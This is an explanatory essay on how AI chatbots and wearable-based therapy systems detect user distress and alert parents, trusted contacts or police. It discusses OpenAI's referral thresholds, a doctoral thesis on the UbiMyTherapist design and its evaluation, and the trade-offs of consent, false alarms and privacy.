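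OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now refer that account. A user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time to be referred. The lower threshold will catch some future attackers, but it will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. The choice between the Empatica wristband's sensitive and strict settings involves the same trade-off.

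Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many were mistakes.

There is less public evidence about false alerts to families. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and that it preferred this to staying silent. Its announcements do not give the number of alerts or the share that were false. Lawsuits are unlikely to provide this evidence, because families have little reason to sue over a false alert that caused only brief awkwardness.

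### UbiMyTherapist

ChatGPT can only react to what people type, but Karim Al Ghoul and colleagues at the University of Ottawa want software to notice distress without waiting for a message. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes the design of UbiMyTherapist ("You Be My Therapist").

In the full design, three models estimate emotion from signals such as pulse, from tone of voice and from text. The system stores their estimates as a running history and combines them with the user's medical records and a library of psychology texts. A language model then writes a reply, or starts the conversation itself when the estimates suggest distress. It might give a driver a short spoken breathing exercise or offer guided meditation to someone at home.

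These systems can help only if the emotion model works. Al Ghoul trained and tested 12 versions on pulse data from 28 volunteers, who had taken a maths test and then relaxed on a virtual beach, some of them with a matching scent. Each version rated one-minute recordings as high or low in arousal, pleasantness and relaxation, using people it had not been trained on. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 71%, and AUROC from 0.52 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

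The networks did worst on unpleasant feelings, which matter most for detecting distress. In classifying pleasantness, the simplest network had the best overall balance, with an F1 of 0.76 for pleasant states and 0.50 for unpleasant ones. It probably either missed at least half of the unpleasant states or was wrong at least half the time when it reported one. The version with the highest accuracy, 70%, had an F1 of only 0.38 for unpleasant states.

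If a system with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity checks a wearer once an hour for 16 hours, and the wearer is distressed in one of them, it would offer help correctly 0.7 times a day and wrongly 4.5 times on average. About one offer in seven would be appropriate. Both figures of 70% are assumptions, because the thesis gives accuracy instead. In a small study, *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers, who could judge the moment better than such a system, responded to a wearable's prompts for 22 days. Most prompts matched something meaningful, but only one in five called for any intervention, not much more than the one in seven calculated above.

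UbiMyTherapist's user study did not test this part. The prototype accepted only text and replied only when users wrote to it, as Popa (2026) also noted in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*. The 24 participants played one of three fictional people: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or a patient with borderline personality disorder. Al Ghoul invented 30 days of emotional data to fit each story, so the system's emotion readings were always right.

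Each participant tried four versions and rated them from 1 to 5. Five mental health professionals separately rated a few of the transcripts.

| Version | Users: felt like therapy | Professionals: overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 2.68 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.82 |
| Also with a textbook on cognitive behavioural therapy | 3.92 | 3.66 |
| Also with medical history and emotional data | 4.50 | 4.02 |

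Users clearly preferred the full version, but based on three users' transcripts, professionals rated it only 0.2 points higher than the version with good instructions. The full version added medical history and emotional data at the same time, so the study can't show which helped. In the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, Al Ghoul interprets the results as confirming the value of real-time emotional context, but the study didn't include any. The team plans to add live prompts from a smartwatch.

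The professionals disagreed about whether such data would be useful. Some thought it could reveal triggers that patients forget between sessions. Others worried that the signals were noisy and that patients would feel measured and dehumanised.

### Consent and the right to answer back

OpenAI asks for consent to its distress alerts more carefully than most wearable makers ask for consent. Under OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager must accept the link to a parent's account. Alerts are then on by default and stop when the teenager turns 18. An adult chooses a Trusted Contact, who must also accept.

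But these choices only decide who hears about a flag, not whether the software looks for signs of distress. In 2025 the German news site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every conversation, including those of paying customers who have opted out of AI training, and had received no answer when it published. OpenAI has since written that its detection works "at scale". None of its announcements mentions a setting that turns the scanning off.

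Teenagers can unlink their accounts from a parent's at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. A 15-year-old who wants privacy for an ordinary reason may have to explain themselves, much like an employee who turns down a stress band that the rest of the team wears. The system allows only one linked adult, and for a few teenagers that parent is the cause of the distress.

Trusted Contact handles this better. The user picks the recipient while well, as in the advance agreements for bipolar disorder. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to get in touch with that person first. The user then has a chance to correct a misunderstanding, though OpenAI does not say that an explanation would stop the alert. The parental rules contain no similar warning for teenagers.

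Users can appeal bans, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal an alert sent to a parent, and an appeal would come too late anyway. Families need a way to check an alert afterwards, but privacy and accuracy conflict. The parent doesn't see the conversation, which protects the teenager when the alert is right. If the alert is wrong, perhaps because the teenager was writing a story, the teenager must either show the parent a private chat or ask to be believed without it.

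A simple improvement would be to tell the user what triggered the flag. Experts interviewed for *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) said that when a wearable reading prompts a chatbot to start a conversation, the chatbot should give the reason, such as a faster heart rate, and let the user ask about it. Someone who had just climbed the stairs could then dismiss the prompt.

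Users may never notice the effects of some inferences. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs of violence. A crime writer might find the chatbot less helpful for a week without knowing why. OpenAI also has its models write "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk forward as context. In the company's tests, these summaries scored a good average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but some may still contain errors that the user can't easily correct.

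### The argument over alerts

The strongest reason for alerts is that some people disclose their distress only to an AI system. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, had a therapist, close parents and a best friend, but confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT before she took her own life. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her mother, Laura Reiley, recalls attributing her daughter's sleeplessness and anxiety to a job search. An alert might have changed how her family read those signs. The optional Trusted Contact feature didn't exist then, and it would have helped only if she had signed up.

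The case for reporting threats to others is similar. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of a Florida prosecution, describes a former bank analyst who typed a detailed plan to kill an ex-girlfriend into a chat and noted there that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Detectives were able to compare the chats with text messages he had sent her, which made the case unusually easy to check, and they arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

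Critics fear that people who know about the monitoring will stop confiding in the chatbot. Huxiu compares the problem with the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which California's highest court held that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. Therapists have worried ever since that dangerous patients will stay silent. Many ChatGPT users may have chosen it because it isn't a therapist with a duty to report. If they start censoring themselves, OpenAI loses the chance to show them a crisis line or alert anyone.

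I know of no study that measures how much these alerts deter people. The effect could be small, since people confide in therapists despite the duty to report. It probably depends on who gets the alert. A message to a chosen friend should deter fewer people than a message to a parent, and a message to the police should deter the most.

The police can also do more harm than any other recipient of an alert. Around one in five people whom American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, by *The Washington Post*'s count, so sending an officer on a false alarm can endanger someone who was safe. For that reason, OpenAI's decision in 2025 not to report self-harm to the police was sensible. But it has left open an exception for teenagers. When it introduced parental alerts, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it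 couldn't reach a parent. Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities in such cases.

That exception is easier to defend than routine reports, because a parent who doesn't answer the phone can't check on the child. An ambulance or a mental health crisis team would be a better first call than the police where one is available.

Companies mostly set their own rules for when to report a user. *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (Axios, 2025) points out that therapists' legal duties to report did not apply to ChatGPT. American law lets a company disclose a user's messages in an emergency, but Huxiu notes that it sets no specific standard for when to do so. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone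 at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa counts two such reports by the company within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either.
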